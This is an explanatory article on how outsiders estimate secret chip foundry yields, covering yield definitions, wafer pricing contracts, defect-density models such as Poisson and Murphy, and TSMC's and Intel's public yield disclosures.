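# Estimating Secret Foundry Yields from Outside the Fab

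## What is a foundry yield, and why is it kept secret?

A chip factory's yield is the share of its chips that pass a stated test. A foundry is a company, or a division of one, that manufactures chips designed by others. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan; Samsung and Intel run foundry divisions alongside their own chip businesses. Foundries almost never publish their yields. Yet yield determines how many usable chips a factory produces and what each one costs, so investors, customers, journalists and governments try to estimate it from outside.

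A foundry has a separate yield for each product it makes, and each yield changes as engineers find and fix the causes of failure. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers, using 305 technologies. A claim about "TSMC's yield" is therefore a claim about some product, on some process, at some date, even if the speaker doesn't say which.

### From wafer to finished chip

Chips are made on a wafer, a disc of silicon that measures 300 mm across at leading-edge factories, or fabs. The fab builds many copies of a circuit side by side, layer by layer, and each copy is a die. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and has a name, such as TSMC's N3, Samsung's SF3 or Intel's 18A. The names are not measurements. The *Wafer Supply Agreement* (2009), under which the chip designer AMD bought wafers from the factories it had just spun off (soon to be GlobalFoundries),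 defined a node as a geometry only "loosely based on minimum line width".

Fabrication and packaging together take hundreds of steps, and the textbook *Microchip Fabrication* notes that nobody performs them perfectly every time. Contamination and variation in the materials cause defects, or flaws in the structures on the wafer. A speck of dirt can ruin a die if it lands across a wire, but may do no harm in an unused corner. Sometimes a whole machine drifts outside its settings, which engineers call an excursion. McKinsey's *Taking the next leap forward in semiconductor yield improvement* describes excursions as especially costly when they go unnoticed until fabrication is over. The fab also scraps some wafers outright.

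The surviving wafers go to wafer sort, the first test of individual dies. A tester presses a probe card, a set of fine contacts, onto the pads of each die and runs electrical checks. Modern machines often probe several dies at once. *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z* describes how the tester stores each result by position in a wafer map, a digital record of passes and failures that stays with the wafer through every later stage.

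Companies test this early mostly to save money, since packaging a faulty die costs as much as packaging a working one. AnySilicon, an industry site, says that whether to use wafer sort is a financial decision that depends on yield, volume and the price of the package, and that some companies also use it to monitor their foundry.

Next a saw cuts the wafer into separate dies, a step called dicing. The dies that passed go on to packaging, where a factory mounts them on a base, connects them and encloses them. That factory may belong to the foundry or to an outside packaging firm. Handling and bonding ruin a few more dies. The finished chips then go through final test. TU Wien's *Sort and Final Test* lists sort and final test as the two times a manufacturer tests its chips. Some chips also undergo burn-in, in which they run under stress to expose early failures.

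WikiChip counts losses at four points (scrapped wafers, dies that fail sort, chips lost in assembly, and chips that fail burn-in) and multiplies the surviving shares to get an overall yield. The overall yield can't exceed the yield at sort, and the two are easy to confuse. "Wafer yield" is also easy to misread. In course notes from the University of Cambridge, it means the fraction of wafers with at least some working dies, while plain "yield" often means the fraction of dies on a wafer that work.

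To discuss yield, a customer and a foundry usually need to agree on one test. AMD and its foundry chose sort, and defined yield as "the actual percentage of Die on a Wafer that conform to the Specifications" at that stage. AMD agreed in advance to lower the target if it moved a test from a later stage to sort, because more dies would then fail at sort and the yield would drop, although nothing in the fab had changed. A die whose circuits all work can also fail a specification because it runs too slowly or draws too much power.

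A yield figure depends on when it was measured as well as on the test used. Foundries often start making real products before they and their customers have fully qualified the process, which is called risk production. During the ramp that follows, output and yield climb towards full volume. The two depend on each other because raising output while most dies fail is expensive. Intel has historically held back its ramp until yield reached at least 50%, according to TechSpot's account of an August 2025 Reuters report, and has usually begun to make a profit at around 70% to 80%.

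### Who pays for the bad dies

A foundry has to process the whole wafer however few of its dies work, so someone has to pay for the failures, normally the customer. According to MacRumors' *TSMC Not Charging Apple for Defective 3nm Chips* (2023), TSMC's customers usually pay for the whole wafer, including defective dies. The alternative, called "known good die" or "die-buy", is to pay only for dies that pass testing.

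Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 and carries 500 dies. If 400 of them work, a customer who pays by the wafer pays $25 per good die. If only 250 work, the customer pays $40 per good die. If the two sides instead agree on a price of $25 per good die, the customer's cost per chip stays the same, and the foundry collects only $6,250 for the wafer with 250 good dies. Low yield can still hurt the customer, because it receives fewer chips per wafer and may run short of product.

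Real contracts mix the two. Under the 2009 agreement, AMD and its foundry set a target yield for each product every quarter. If wafers came in below an agreed percentage of that target, the foundry had to issue a credit or deliver extra wafers to make up the missing dies. For products other than microprocessors, the companies could also switch to die-buy pricing.

Two years later, AMD and GlobalFoundries rewrote the terms. AMD (2011) announced that it would pay a fixed price per wafer on the older 45nm process and a price based on good dies on the newer 32nm one, and presented the change as an incentive for GlobalFoundries to keep improving its 32nm yields. AMD's *Wafer Supply Agreement Amendment No. 1* (2011) added a target yield curve and a yield bonus. It also required AMD to make $430 million in extra payments during 2012, provided the foundry kept capacity available, even if yields fell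 below the curve. The companies planned for AMD to go back to paying the foundry's costs plus a margin in 2012, but that March they agreed on negotiated wafer prices instead and dropped the extra payments. An outsider who knew how much AMD paid in those years could not have worked out a yield without also knowing which pricing method applied.

Even a customer that pays only for good dies may still bear the cost of the defective ones. In August 2023 The Information reported that TSMC was absorbing the cost of defects in the 3nm chips it made for Apple, and TechNode's *TSMC to eat costs of defective 3nm chips under new agreement* (2023) described the deal as potentially worth billions of dollars to Apple. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo disagreed. According to Cult of Mac's *Apple's sweetheart deal with TSMC isn't as sweet as we thought*, he said that Apple has always bought finished chips at the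 start of a new node, and that TSMC builds most of the cost of the bad chips into the price of the good ones.

In both accounts, Apple pays only for chips that work, but the accounts differ over how TSMC set the price. If the price already allowed for a low yield, Apple was paying for the failures TSMC expected, and TSMC bore only the risk of a yield lower than expected. Such pricing involves guesswork in any case, because a manufacturer on a new process has to price volume production at a yield it has not reached yet, as the semiconductor industry site SemiWiki points out. The terms may also change. Brett Simpson of Arete Research, cited in TechNode's *TSMC's 3nm yield rate reportedly just 55%* (2023), expected Apple might move to paying by the wafer, at up to $17,000 each, once yields had risen.

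### Who knows the figure, and why they keep quiet

The foundry's own yield engineers have the fullest view because they can compare measurements taken during fabrication with sort results. Each customer sees only part of this data. AMD, for example, could ask for sort data and yield updates on all its products, as well as trends in defect density (the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre) at each fab for the technologies it used. It had no right to inspect other customers' terms, and its staff had to follow procedures that kept their work inside the fab separate from everyone else's. Customers elsewhere may get less. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Importance Of Secure Data Sharing* describes design companies that are responsible for a chip's quality but cannot match the fab's process measurements to their own test results.

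Packaging and test firms also hold some yield data. Semiconductor Engineering's *Sharing Secure Chip Data For Analytics* explains that a factory that probes wafers may send its map to the factory that assembles the chips. Anyone with the map can count the dies that passed, so these firms could know the sort yield of a product they handle while knowing little about why the other dies failed. The same article says that the supply chain is too complicated for any one company to hold all the data, and that even firms that both design and make their chips restrict it internally.

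The most immediate reason for keeping yields secret is financial. According to TechInsights, foundry prices are well known in the industry but the costs behind them are not. Its *Semiconductor Manufacturing Economics* offers buyers cost models to use in negotiation. A buyer who pays per good die could calculate the foundry's margin if it also knew the yield and the cost of a wafer. Customers also prefer to keep yields from their competitors, because yield strongly affects what a chip costs them.

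Foundries also worry about rivals. *Securing Fab Data*, from the industry's trade association SEMI, lists yield models alongside process recipes and chip layouts among the sensitive data a fab holds. In March 2023, when the US government asked applicants for chip subsidies for detailed financial information, the South Korean materials scientist Hwang Cheol-seong warned that officials could infer a company's technology from its cost structure. Quoted in Daum's *CHIPS Act money may not be worth the trouble*, he feared that the knowledge would end up with the American memory maker Micron. Although he was describing only a possible leak, his warning shows how much a specialist thought cost data alone could reveal.

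Yields also matter to shareholders. In its 2011 announcement, AMD estimated that it would spend $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion on wafers that year, and warned that the estimate rested partly on the yields it expected from GlobalFoundries. Anyone who knew the actual yields could have revised that estimate and their view of AMD's profits. Listed companies tend to avoid giving figures for their yields. TSMC's annual report for 2025 describes "excellent progress" in yield for its 2nm process but gives no number. When Reuters published leaked figures for Intel's 18A process in August 2025, Intel disputed them and declined to supply its own, TechSpot reported. Such a denial is hard to check and commits the company to little, whereas a published figure would lead investors to ask for a new one every quarter.

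Contracts turn these preferences into obligations. AMD and its foundry had to protect each other's confidential information for five years after disclosure or two years after the contract ended, whichever came later, with exceptions such as disclosures required by law. AMD filed the contract with the US securities regulator with many of the commercial terms blacked out. In its *Form 10-Q* (2020), AMD still withheld parts of the 2012 amendment on the ground that they "would be competitively harmful if publicly disclosed". Even an uncensored copy of the original agreement would not show the target yields, because the parties set them in separate written agreements each quarter.

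### What outsiders can observe

Without the wafer map, an outsider has to estimate yield from other evidence and assumptions. Even an insider's figure may need assumptions to interpret. One contributor to a SemiWiki forum thread warned that a quoted yield might refer to a test chip, a small or large block of memory, or a real product, and that good results on memory may not carry over to a complex chip. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, including supply-chain checks, which are an analyst's private enquiries among suppliers, customers and packaging or test firms.

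| Evidence | What the outsider observes | What the outsider has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosures | A defect trend, a test-chip result, a milestone or a phrase about progress | That the product behaves like the test chip; the size of the product's die; any scale missing from a chart |
| Purchased chips | Die size, layout, switched-off blocks and the versions on sale | How many dies the maker threw away; that it switched blocks off because of defects and not to create a cheaper version |
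| Company accounts | Revenue, margins, inventories and write-downs across many products | Wafer volumes and costs; the mix of products; which side pays for bad dies |
| Leaks | A number or document, often second-hand | That the source had access; which die, test and date the number refers to |
| Supply-chain checks | Remarks about orders, deliveries and shortages | How many wafers the foundry started; that a change came from yield and not from demand or packaging |

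## What does a quoted yield percentage mean without the die size and the test?

A 60% yield could come from a process that ruins almost every large AI chip, or from one that makes phone chips with little loss. A phone processor covers about 1 cm², while the main die of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, covers a little over 8 cm². If the 60% refers to the phone chip, an 8 cm² die on the same process would yield only about 2% to 5%. If it refers to the 8 cm² die, the phone chip would yield about 94%. These results come from two short formulas, and most outside estimates of yield use one of them.

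### From defects to yield

The simplest model assumes that killer defects land on the wafer at random, each independently of the others, and that a single one kills a die. Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, derives the yield from these assumptions. Let A be the area of the die in square centimetres and D0 the defect density per square centimetre. The average die then collects A × D0 defects. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives the share of dies that collect none:

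Y = exp(−A·D0)

Here Y is the yield, and exp(−x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. When dies have an average of one defect each, 37% of them have none, because others have two or three. Doubling the die area squares the yield, so a 60% yield falls to 36%. *Lec 10*, an MIT lecture (Boning, 2008), describes early factory data that followed this pattern, with yield on a logarithmic scale falling roughly in a straight line as chips got larger.

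Defects tend to arrive in groups, for example when a machine sprays a burst of particles over one part of a wafer. Several then hit the same die, but the extra ones don't lower the yield because the first has already ruined that die. *Economics*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), shows two wafers with 22 chips each. Scattered defects leave 12 good chips on one wafer, and clustered defects leave 17 on the other. The Poisson formula ignores clustering, so it usually underestimates the yield of large dies.

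B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs dealt with this by letting the defect density vary. Suppose half of a fab's wafers have 0.1 defects per cm² and the other half have 0.3. An 8 cm² die yields 45% on the cleaner wafers and 9% on the dirtier ones, or 27% on average. The Poisson formula with the average density of 0.2 gives only 20%. Murphy assumed a smoother spread, with densities running from zero to twice the average and clustering around the average itself. Averaging the Poisson formula over that spread gives Murphy's model:

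Y = ((1 − exp(−A·D0)) / (A·D0))²

The symbols mean the same as before, except that D0 is now the average of the varying densities. Both models can also be used to find D0 from the yield and die area. For Poisson, D0 = −ln(Y)/A, where ln is the natural logarithm. Murphy's formula can't be rearranged this simply, but a computer can solve it for D0 numerically.

| | 1 cm² die | 8 cm² die |
|---|---|---|
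| Yield at D0 = 0.2 per cm², Poisson | 82% | 20% |
| Yield at D0 = 0.2 per cm², Murphy | 82% | 25% |
| D0 implied by a 60% yield, Poisson | 0.51 per cm² | 0.064 per cm² |
| D0 implied by a 60% yield, Murphy | 0.53 per cm² | 0.067 per cm² |

The die size changes the implied defect density by a factor of eight, while the choice of model changes it by about 5%. The model matters more when predicting the yield of a very large die from a defect density. In *Intel 18A Yields Are Actually Okay, And The Math Checks Out*, AleksandarK used a density of 0.4 defects per cm² for Intel's 18A process to calculate a yield of 64% for a 114 mm² tile of the Panther Lake processor, but only 8% (Murphy) or 3% (Poisson) for an 858 mm² die, the largest that fits on a standard photomask. Leachman considers the Poisson model accurate for dies below 0.25 cm², or when the average die has fewer than one defect.

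Engineers with good data often use a third formula, the negative binomial model:

Y = (1 + A·D0/α)^(−α)

The lower the extra parameter α, the stronger the clustering. At α = 5, the result is close to Murphy's. At α = 1, an 8 cm² die with D0 = 0.2 yields 38%, almost twice the Poisson figure. The US chip industry adopted this model in its 1997 technology roadmap, according to Semiconductor Digest, and researchers still use it, for example in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026). Outsiders seldom know α, though, and Leachman says Murphy's model is a common choice when nobody has the defect data needed to estimate α.

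### Losses that don't come from random defects

All three formulas assume that random defects cause every failure. But fabs also have systematic losses, such as when two layers are misaligned across a whole wafer or a film is too thin near the edge. Leachman accounts for these with an extra factor, Y_S, in Y = Y_S × exp(−A·D0), where Y_S is the share of dies that escape systematic problems.

Ignoring systematic losses can badly distort an estimate. In 2002 and 2003 Leachman and Neil Berglund surveyed fabs at five companies and used wafer maps to separate systematic losses from random ones. One chip, on a 250nm process, had an area of 0.75 cm² and a yield of 57%. Systematic problems alone would have left 70% of its dies working, and random defects alone would have left 82%. The 82% figure implies a D0 of 0.27 per cm². An outsider who knew only the yield and the area would have calculated 0.75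 per cm² from the Poisson formula, nearly three times too high. For a 3 cm² die on the same process, that outsider would predict a yield of 11%, while the better estimate is about 31% if systematic losses stay the same.

Systematic losses were larger than random ones for eight of the eleven devices in the survey. Those processes are more than two decades old, so the proportions may differ today.

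Even a quoted defect density (D0) is ambiguous, because some yield models count only the critical area, the part of a die where a defect would cause a fault. Graening, Talukdar and colleagues (2025) assume in their open-source cost model, *CATCH*, that the critical area is 70% of a die at 3nm and 50% at 40nm. At 0.2 defects per cm², the Poisson model gives an 8 cm² die a yield of 20% if its whole area is vulnerable and 33% if only 70% is.

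### Which dies count as good?

Functional yield is the share of dies whose circuits work at all. Parametric yield is the share of those working dies that also meet the limits on speed, power and leakage (the current a chip wastes when its transistors are off). Irrational Analysis's *Brief Intel 18A Yield Note* explains the difference with a car factory. If 80% of the cars run, and half of those reach the planned speed and fuel economy, the factory's overall yield is 40%. A second factory where 99% of the cars run would have an overall yield of only about 5% if just 5% of its running cars met the plan.

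The company selling the chip sets those limits. Boning shows what happened to 100 chips of one design, of which the maker shipped only about 30. The maker sorted those 30 into three speed grades, 400, 350 and 300 MHz, and rejected anything slower. Other chips didn't work at all or had memory that the maker couldn't repair. If customers had accepted a 250 MHz version, the yield would have risen without any change in the fab.

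Wafer test and final test can also give different yields for the same dies, partly because tests miss faults. Graening and colleagues calculate the pass rate as 1 − K(1 − Y), where Y is the true yield and K is the share of faults that the test catches. If 60% of dies are good and the wafer test catches 90% of the bad ones, 64% will pass. The extra four points are bad dies that may fail later, after someone has paid to package them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures*, model a test that sometimes rejects good dies as well as passing bad ones. If such a test is right 95% of the time for both good and bad dies, 59% will pass when 60% are good.

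Makers can also harvest a partly defective die, which means selling it with its faulty blocks switched off. In 2006 an IBM executive, Tom Reeves, said a maker would be lucky to get a yield of 10% or 20% on a chip like the Cell processor, which had eight identical cores alongside its main one. The PlayStation 3 needed only seven of the eight. According to Tom's Hardware's *Could 10 - 20% yields for Cell processors lead to problems for Sony PS3?*, Reeves thought this kind of redundancy could raise yields to 40% at best.

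The H100 is a more recent example. In *100x Defect Tolerance*, from the rival AI chip maker Cerebras, Willison notes that the H100 die has 144 cores and the product needs only 132. Willison also gives a reported density of 0.1 defects per cm² for TSMC's 5nm process. At that density, the Poisson formula predicts that 44% of the 814 mm² dies have no defects. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the die's area consists of cores the maker can switch off one at a time, and that the other half has no spares. Then 67% of dies would be good enough to sell. Liu and colleagues point out that one can't calculate the yield of a chip with spare parts by multiplying the yields of its blocks. They simulate random faults many times and count how often enough connected cores survive.

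Memory repair has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Designers include spare memory cells, which the maker switches in to replace faulty ones. A yield quoted "without repair" can therefore be lower than the yield of a finished product with the same defects.

### Which wafers, and which chip?

At a conference in December 2019, TSMC reported an average yield of about 80% on a 5nm test chip, with a peak of more than 90%. In *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, Cutress (2019) estimated the chip's area at 17.9 mm² from the amount of memory on it and the size of each memory cell. Cutress calculated that an 80% yield on such a small die implies 1.27 defects per cm², and that a 100 mm² phone processor at the same defect density would have yielded about 32%.

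Using the peak yield would have given a much more optimistic estimate. Under Murphy's model, a 90% yield on the same test chip implies about 0.59 defects per cm², which gives a yield of 57% for the phone processor. But the peak reflects only the foundry's best wafer, and customers receive all the wafers, including the bad ones.

Cutress also wasn't sure which of two test chips the 80% referred to. If it referred to a 5.4 mm² chip containing only memory, the defect density would have been 4.26 per cm² and the phone processor would have yielded 5%. According to Cadence, which sells chip-design software, TSMC specified that the memory yields were "without repair", so a product with spare memory cells might yield more than the calculation suggests. Cutress also noted that a test chip may count as a success if it merely turns on, so a product with tight speed requirements might yield less.

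An average yield can also leave out some dies. Dies near the rim of a wafer fail more often, and foundries typically exclude them from yield calculations, according to IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield*. In Leachman and Berglund's survey, the yield of the whole wafer was 85% to 99% of the yield in the middle. At 85%, a whole-wafer yield of 60% means a yield of 71% in the middle. The yield at the single best position can overstate the average even more. In Leachman's example, a product averaged 43% across 755 wafers but yielded 57% at the best position.

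A quoted die yield may leave out wafers that never reached the test. Fabs process wafers in lots, often of 25. If a fab breaks or scraps one wafer in every such lot before the test, a die yield of 60% on the other 24 means that 57.6% of all the dies it started passed.

### Multiplying the factors

These losses come one after another, so the total yield is a product:

Y_total = Y_line × Y_die × Y_parametric × Y_packaging

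Y_line is the share of wafers that survive fabrication. Y_die is the share of working dies on those wafers, which combines the systematic factor with the defect-limited yield from the Poisson or Murphy formula. Y_parametric is the share of working dies that meet the specification, and Y_packaging is the share of packaged chips that pass final test. Each factor has to cover only what survived the earlier stages, or the same failure will be counted twice.

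The table follows a 1 cm² die on a process with D0 = 0.2 per cm². All the values except the defect-limited yield are invented. The last column adds one loss at a time, with scrapped wafers last because quoted yields often exclude them.

| Loss included | Share that survives | Yield someone could quote |
|---|---|---|
| Random defects | 82% | 82% |
| Systematic problems | 92% | 75% |
| Speed, power and leakage limits | 85% | 64% |
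| Packaging and final test | 96% | 62% |
| Scrapped wafers | 96% | 59% |

A process engineer could correctly report this yield as 82% and a finance department could correctly report it as 59%. Someone who mistook the 59% for a pure defect yield would calculate a D0 of 0.53, more than twice the real value.

Packaging matters more when one product contains several dies. Graening and colleagues multiply together each die's chance of being good. If eight dies are each 99% likely to be good, almost 8% of packages contain at least one bad die, even with perfect assembly. Liu and colleagues also separate two bonding steps, one attaching the dies to an interposer (a slab of silicon that connects them) and one attaching the interposer to the package base. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, another 4% of packages are lost.

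News about one factor is therefore weak evidence about total yield. When an analyst firm wrote that Intel had fixed its wafer-to-wafer variation on 18A, Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* cautioned that defect density and parametric yield might still fall short of Intel's targets.

### What a usable yield claim must state

Few public claims come with everything an outsider needs. The die area and the test are usually the most important details to find out, because either can change the meaning of the number completely. A full claim would give:

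- the process node, the product and the area of its die;
- whether the chip is a test chip or a product for sale;
- the stage of testing, and any limits on speed, power and leakage;
- whether repaired and harvested dies count as good;
- whether the figure is an average or a best result, and how many wafers it covers;
- whether it includes scrapped wafers and dies at the edge;
- the date of production and the stage of the ramp;
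- for a defect density, the yield model and whether the area means the whole die or only its critical part.

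## What do foundries disclose at conferences and symposia?

Foundries disclose evidence about yield mostly at customer events and in engineering conference papers. At the events, they show charts of defect density falling over time. In the papers, they report the yield of a test chip that contains a large block of memory. Both come from the foundry's own measurements, so they are better evidence than rumours, but the foundry chooses what to show and when.

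### Defect density before and after mass production

At its annual technology symposia, TSMC has often shown charts comparing a new process with its predecessors. The charts plot defect density against the number of quarters before or after each process entered mass production, so that processes launched years apart can appear on the same chart.

In August 2020, TSMC showed two charts comparing its 5nm process, N5, with its 7nm process, N7. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, used the second chart to estimate N5's defect density at 0.10 to 0.11 defects per cm². N7 had reached 0.09 three quarters after volume production began. Under Murphy's model, a density of 0.105 gives a yield of 90% for a 1 cm² phone processor and 46% for an 8 cm² AI chip.

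The second chart had a linear vertical axis. If such an axis starts at zero, a reader can work out every value from one known value, because a point twice as high represents twice the defect density. The first chart's axis was logarithmic, so equal distances represented equal ratios, and a reader would need two known values. With no known values, a reader can only see which process is ahead.

TSMC disclosed less in its April 2025 chart. The chart compared the defect density of N2, TSMC's first process with gate-all-around transistors (in which the gate surrounds the channel), with that of N3, N5 and N7, from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* describes the shapes of the curves but gives no values, and it is inconsistent about their order. It first places N2 below all three predecessors at the same stage, but later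 describes N2 as starting above N5 and closely following N3. TweakTown's *TSMC's new 2nm node progressing smoothly* has N2 level with N5 and ahead of the other two. Tom's Hardware also printed a version of the chart that an AI image generator had redrawn, so measurements taken from that image may be unreliable.

N2 was two quarters away from mass production at the time, and the chart's axis began only one quarter earlier, so it could show very little N2 data. The older processes had nine quarters each. TSMC attributed falling defect density to high production volume and a wide variety of products, which help engineers find problems sooner. It also said that N2 had more new tape-outs (finished designs sent to the fab) than its predecessors.

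The foundry decides when mass production begins, and that date affects the whole curve. If a foundry postpones mass production by two quarters because too many chips fail, its engineers keep removing defects in the meantime. The curve then looks better, because the process reaches the point marked "two quarters before mass production" with fewer defects than it would have had on the original schedule.

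By the 2026 symposium, N2 was in volume production and TSMC had a year of new data, but its public statements were vaguer than before. TSMC (2026) referred to the "strong yield performance" of its 2nm technology, and Nenni (2026), in *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology*, reports an "improved yield learning curve". Neither gives a yield figure. Nenni also reports that TSMC expected first-year output of 2nm to be 45% higher than that of 3nm. But TSMC was ramping up five phases of 2nm fabs in a single year, so the increase could come from more wafers rather than better yield.

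TSMC did publish one yield figure in Taiwan that May. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) reports a yield above 98% for the company's largest CoWoS packages, which join processors and memory on a shared base. That figure covers only the packaging step and doesn't measure how many processor dies worked beforehand.

Intel's best-known chart of this kind dates from 2014, when its 14nm process was running late. The chart compared the yield of 14nm processors with the earlier record of 22nm, on a vertical axis with no numbers. Investors could see that 14nm trailed 22nm and was improving, but not whether the gap was between 80% and 85% or between 30% and 60%, which would have meant very different costs per chip. The publicly known delay was arguably better evidence of the size of the problem. 14nm arrived a year late because of poor yield, according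 to 高 (2026) in *英特尔14A传来重大进展*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

### Yields of memory test chips

Foundries present papers on new processes at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM) each December and the VLSI Symposium each June. The test chips in these papers usually include 256 megabits of SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. SRAM is useful for finding defects because it packs hundreds of millions of copies of one tiny circuit tightly together, and a tester can locate each cell that fails.

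TSMC's 5nm paper at IEDM in 2019 reported the 80% average yield that Cutress used to calculate a 32% yield for a phone processor. The paper didn't give the test chip's area, so Cutress worked it out from two other figures. One memory cell measured 0.021 square micrometres, so 256 million cells would cover 5.4 mm². Memory made up 30% of the chip, which implies a total area of 17.9 mm².

The arithmetic is right, but the area is probably too small because Cutress counted only the memory cells and left out the circuits needed to select and read them. In a 7nm example from SemiWiki, a finished block holds 25 megabits per mm², compared with 37 calculated from the cells alone. For TSMC's 5nm generation, Lammers, writing in Semiconductor Digest, gives 32 megabits per mm², compared with 48 for the cells alone. The table repeats the calculation using 32 megabits per mm².

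| | Memory cells only | Whole memory block |
|---|---|---|
| Area of 256 megabits | 5.4 mm² | 8.0 mm² |
| Area of the chip, if memory is 30% of it | 17.9 mm² | 26.7 mm² |
| Defect density at 80% yield (Murphy) | 1.27 per cm² | 0.85 per cm² |
| Yield of a 100 mm² product (Murphy) | 32% | 45% |
| Yield of a 100 mm² product (Poisson) | 29% | 43% |

The area assumed for the test chip changes the yield estimate by 13 percentage points, far more than the choice of yield model does. David Schor of WikiChip told Cutress that even 32% seemed a little low for a process in risk production, and his view fits the larger area better.

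Eight months later, the symposium chart put N5 at about 0.1 defects per cm², roughly an eighth of the corrected figure. TSMC had certainly improved the process in between. *TSMC Unveils Details of 5nm CMOS Production Technology Platform* (Draper, 2020) notes that the IEDM paper already described a declining defect density. Authors also submit conference papers months ahead, so the 80% may have been out of date by December. The two figures may also measure different things. One bad cell can fail a memory chip without spares, while ordinary logic has more open space where a small defect may do no harm. An outsider who assumed 0.85 defects per cm² for the first 5nm phones would probably have been too pessimistic.

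TSMC reported "95 percent peak yields with no repair" for N2 at IEDM in 2024, according to Lammers. The test chips again held 256 megabits of memory, along with a graphics processor and other circuits. At TSMC's stated N2 density of 38.1 megabits per mm², the memory covers 6.7 mm². If the memory again filled 30% of the chip, the 95% implies 0.23 defects per cm², and a 100 mm² product would yield 80%. If the 95% referred to the memory alone, the defect density would be 0.77 per cm² and the product would yield 49%. Both product yields overestimate the average, because 95% was the peak.

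Memory yields are hard to compare across generations because the memory keeps shrinking. At the densities above, 256 megabits takes up 10.2 mm² on 7nm, 8.0 mm² on 5nm and 6.7 mm² on 2nm. Under the Poisson model, a 90% yield on that memory implies 1.03 defects per cm² on 7nm but 1.57 on 2nm. A foundry could therefore report the same memory yield on both nodes even if its defect density were about 50% higher on 2nm.

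Here too, a reported yield may be an average or may come from a good batch. AnandTech reported that the average yield of N2's 256-megabit memory rose from around 35% in April 2023 to around 70% in March 2024, and separately that the yield exceeded 80%, "depending on the batch". Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* gives more than 50% for April 2023. Perhaps that figure also came from the better batches.

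In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the same kind of memory was yielding close to 90% on A14, a process due to enter mass production in the second half of 2028. In April the figure had been above 80%. Tom's Hardware concludes that A14 is maturing considerably faster than N2 did, which seems right whichever N2 figure one uses. The size of the lead is less certain, because Wei didn't say whether his figure was an average or came from the best batch. The improvement since April may also be greater than it sounds, because under the Poisson model, going from 80% to 90% means roughly halving the number of fatal defects per memory block.

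### Intel's claims about 14A

Intel published a defect density for its 18A process in September 2024, but its later statements about 18A have mostly lacked numbers. Zuhair, in *Intel’s ‘Highly-Anticipated’ 18A Node Achieves Record-Low Defect Density*, reports Intel's claim that the density had reached an all-time low. Engineers remove defects throughout the life of a process, so a healthy process should reach a new low nearly every quarter. According to Nenni (2026), in *Intel Foundry Expands the 18A Platform with 18A-P*, Intel said at the VLSI Symposium in June 2026 that defects on 18A were falling faster than it had projected. The press release from Intel (2026) gives precise figures for speed, power and heat, but none for defects or yield.

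Intel has been even more positive about 14A, the successor to 18A. In August 2026 its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, told an investor conference that 14A's defect density was ahead of the company's target curve. He said that Intel was reducing defects faster than on any previous node, but also that "we have not seen this performance since 22nm". These remarks don't quite agree, since the second implies that 22nm may have done as well or better. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* cautiously concludes that 14A's progress looks at least as healthy as 22nm's did in about 2010.

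Zinsner was describing a rate of improvement. A process that goes from 2.0 to 0.8 defects per cm² in a year has improved faster than one that goes from 0.6 to 0.4, but still has twice as many defects. As Tom's Hardware points out, 14A may have more defects today than 22nm had two years before its mass production.

The same article warns that Intel may no longer count defects as it did 16 years ago, because wafer processing and inspection equipment have both advanced. It is unclear whether such a change would make 14A look better or worse against 22nm. Better inspection finds smaller flaws, which would make 14A look worse. It also helps engineers tell which flaws kill a chip, and 14A would look better if Intel now counts only those.

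高 notes that several of Intel's nodes between 22nm and 14A went badly. 14nm was late, the first version of 10nm failed, and Intel cancelled 20A. 18A still had a high defect density when it entered production, and Intel disclosed almost nothing about its progress on Intel 4 and Intel 3, according to 高. Doing better than these nodes is good news for Intel, but it is a lower bar than the comparison with 22nm suggests.

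There are also reasons to take the claim seriously. TrendForce's *Intel CFO Says 14A Defect Reduction Fastest Since 22nm* (2026) cites the Chinese site ijiwei, which argues that a fast decline in defects means more on 14A because the process introduces three difficult technologies at once. Ijiwei still treats the decline as an early indicator and expects risk production, planned for the second half of 2027, to be the real test. Zinsner also said that outside customers had moved on from reviewing technical data to asking how much capacity they could have. Those customers see far more evidence than the public does, so large orders from them would be a better indicator of 14A's progress than any of Intel's comparisons.

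Intel's other benchmarks are just as hard to check. According to TrendForce, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said in July 2026 that 14A's memory yield and defect density were ahead of schedule. Zinsner has said that 14A's yield is ahead of 18A's at the same stage. Outsiders have seen neither the schedule nor the full 18A yield curve. Digital Citizen's *Intel 14A Defect Density Progress Could Point to an Earlier 2028 Launch* reports a defect density of 0.5 in June 2026 and a target of 0.1 to 0.2 by early 2027, without giving a unit or a source.

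### Why true figures can still mislead

A foundry would risk a lot by publishing a false figure. Some customers receive defect data under contract, as AMD did, and would notice a chart that contradicted it. Listed companies also face lawsuits if they mislead investors about facts. So it is reasonable to assume these disclosures are usually true and to concentrate on what they leave out.

Spare cells can replace faulty memory cells, but most logic has no spares. The 100 mm² processor in the table has a yield of 45% before any repair. If 30% of its area were memory and spares could fix every fault there, its yield would rise to 57%. A foundry that quotes a memory yield after repair could hide a defect density that would ruin much of the logic on a real processor. Tom's Hardware cautions that even a high memory yield mainly shows a low defect density and good uniformity on a very repetitive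 structure.

A die can pass the memory test and still be too slow for the product the foundry has promised its customers while its transistors are short of their performance target. When Wei gave A14's memory yield as close to 90%, he also said its transistors had reached close to 90% of their performance target. N2 was at a little over 80% of its target in April 2023. A defect-density chart also misses slow dies if the foundry has counted only random defects and left out systematic and parametric losses.

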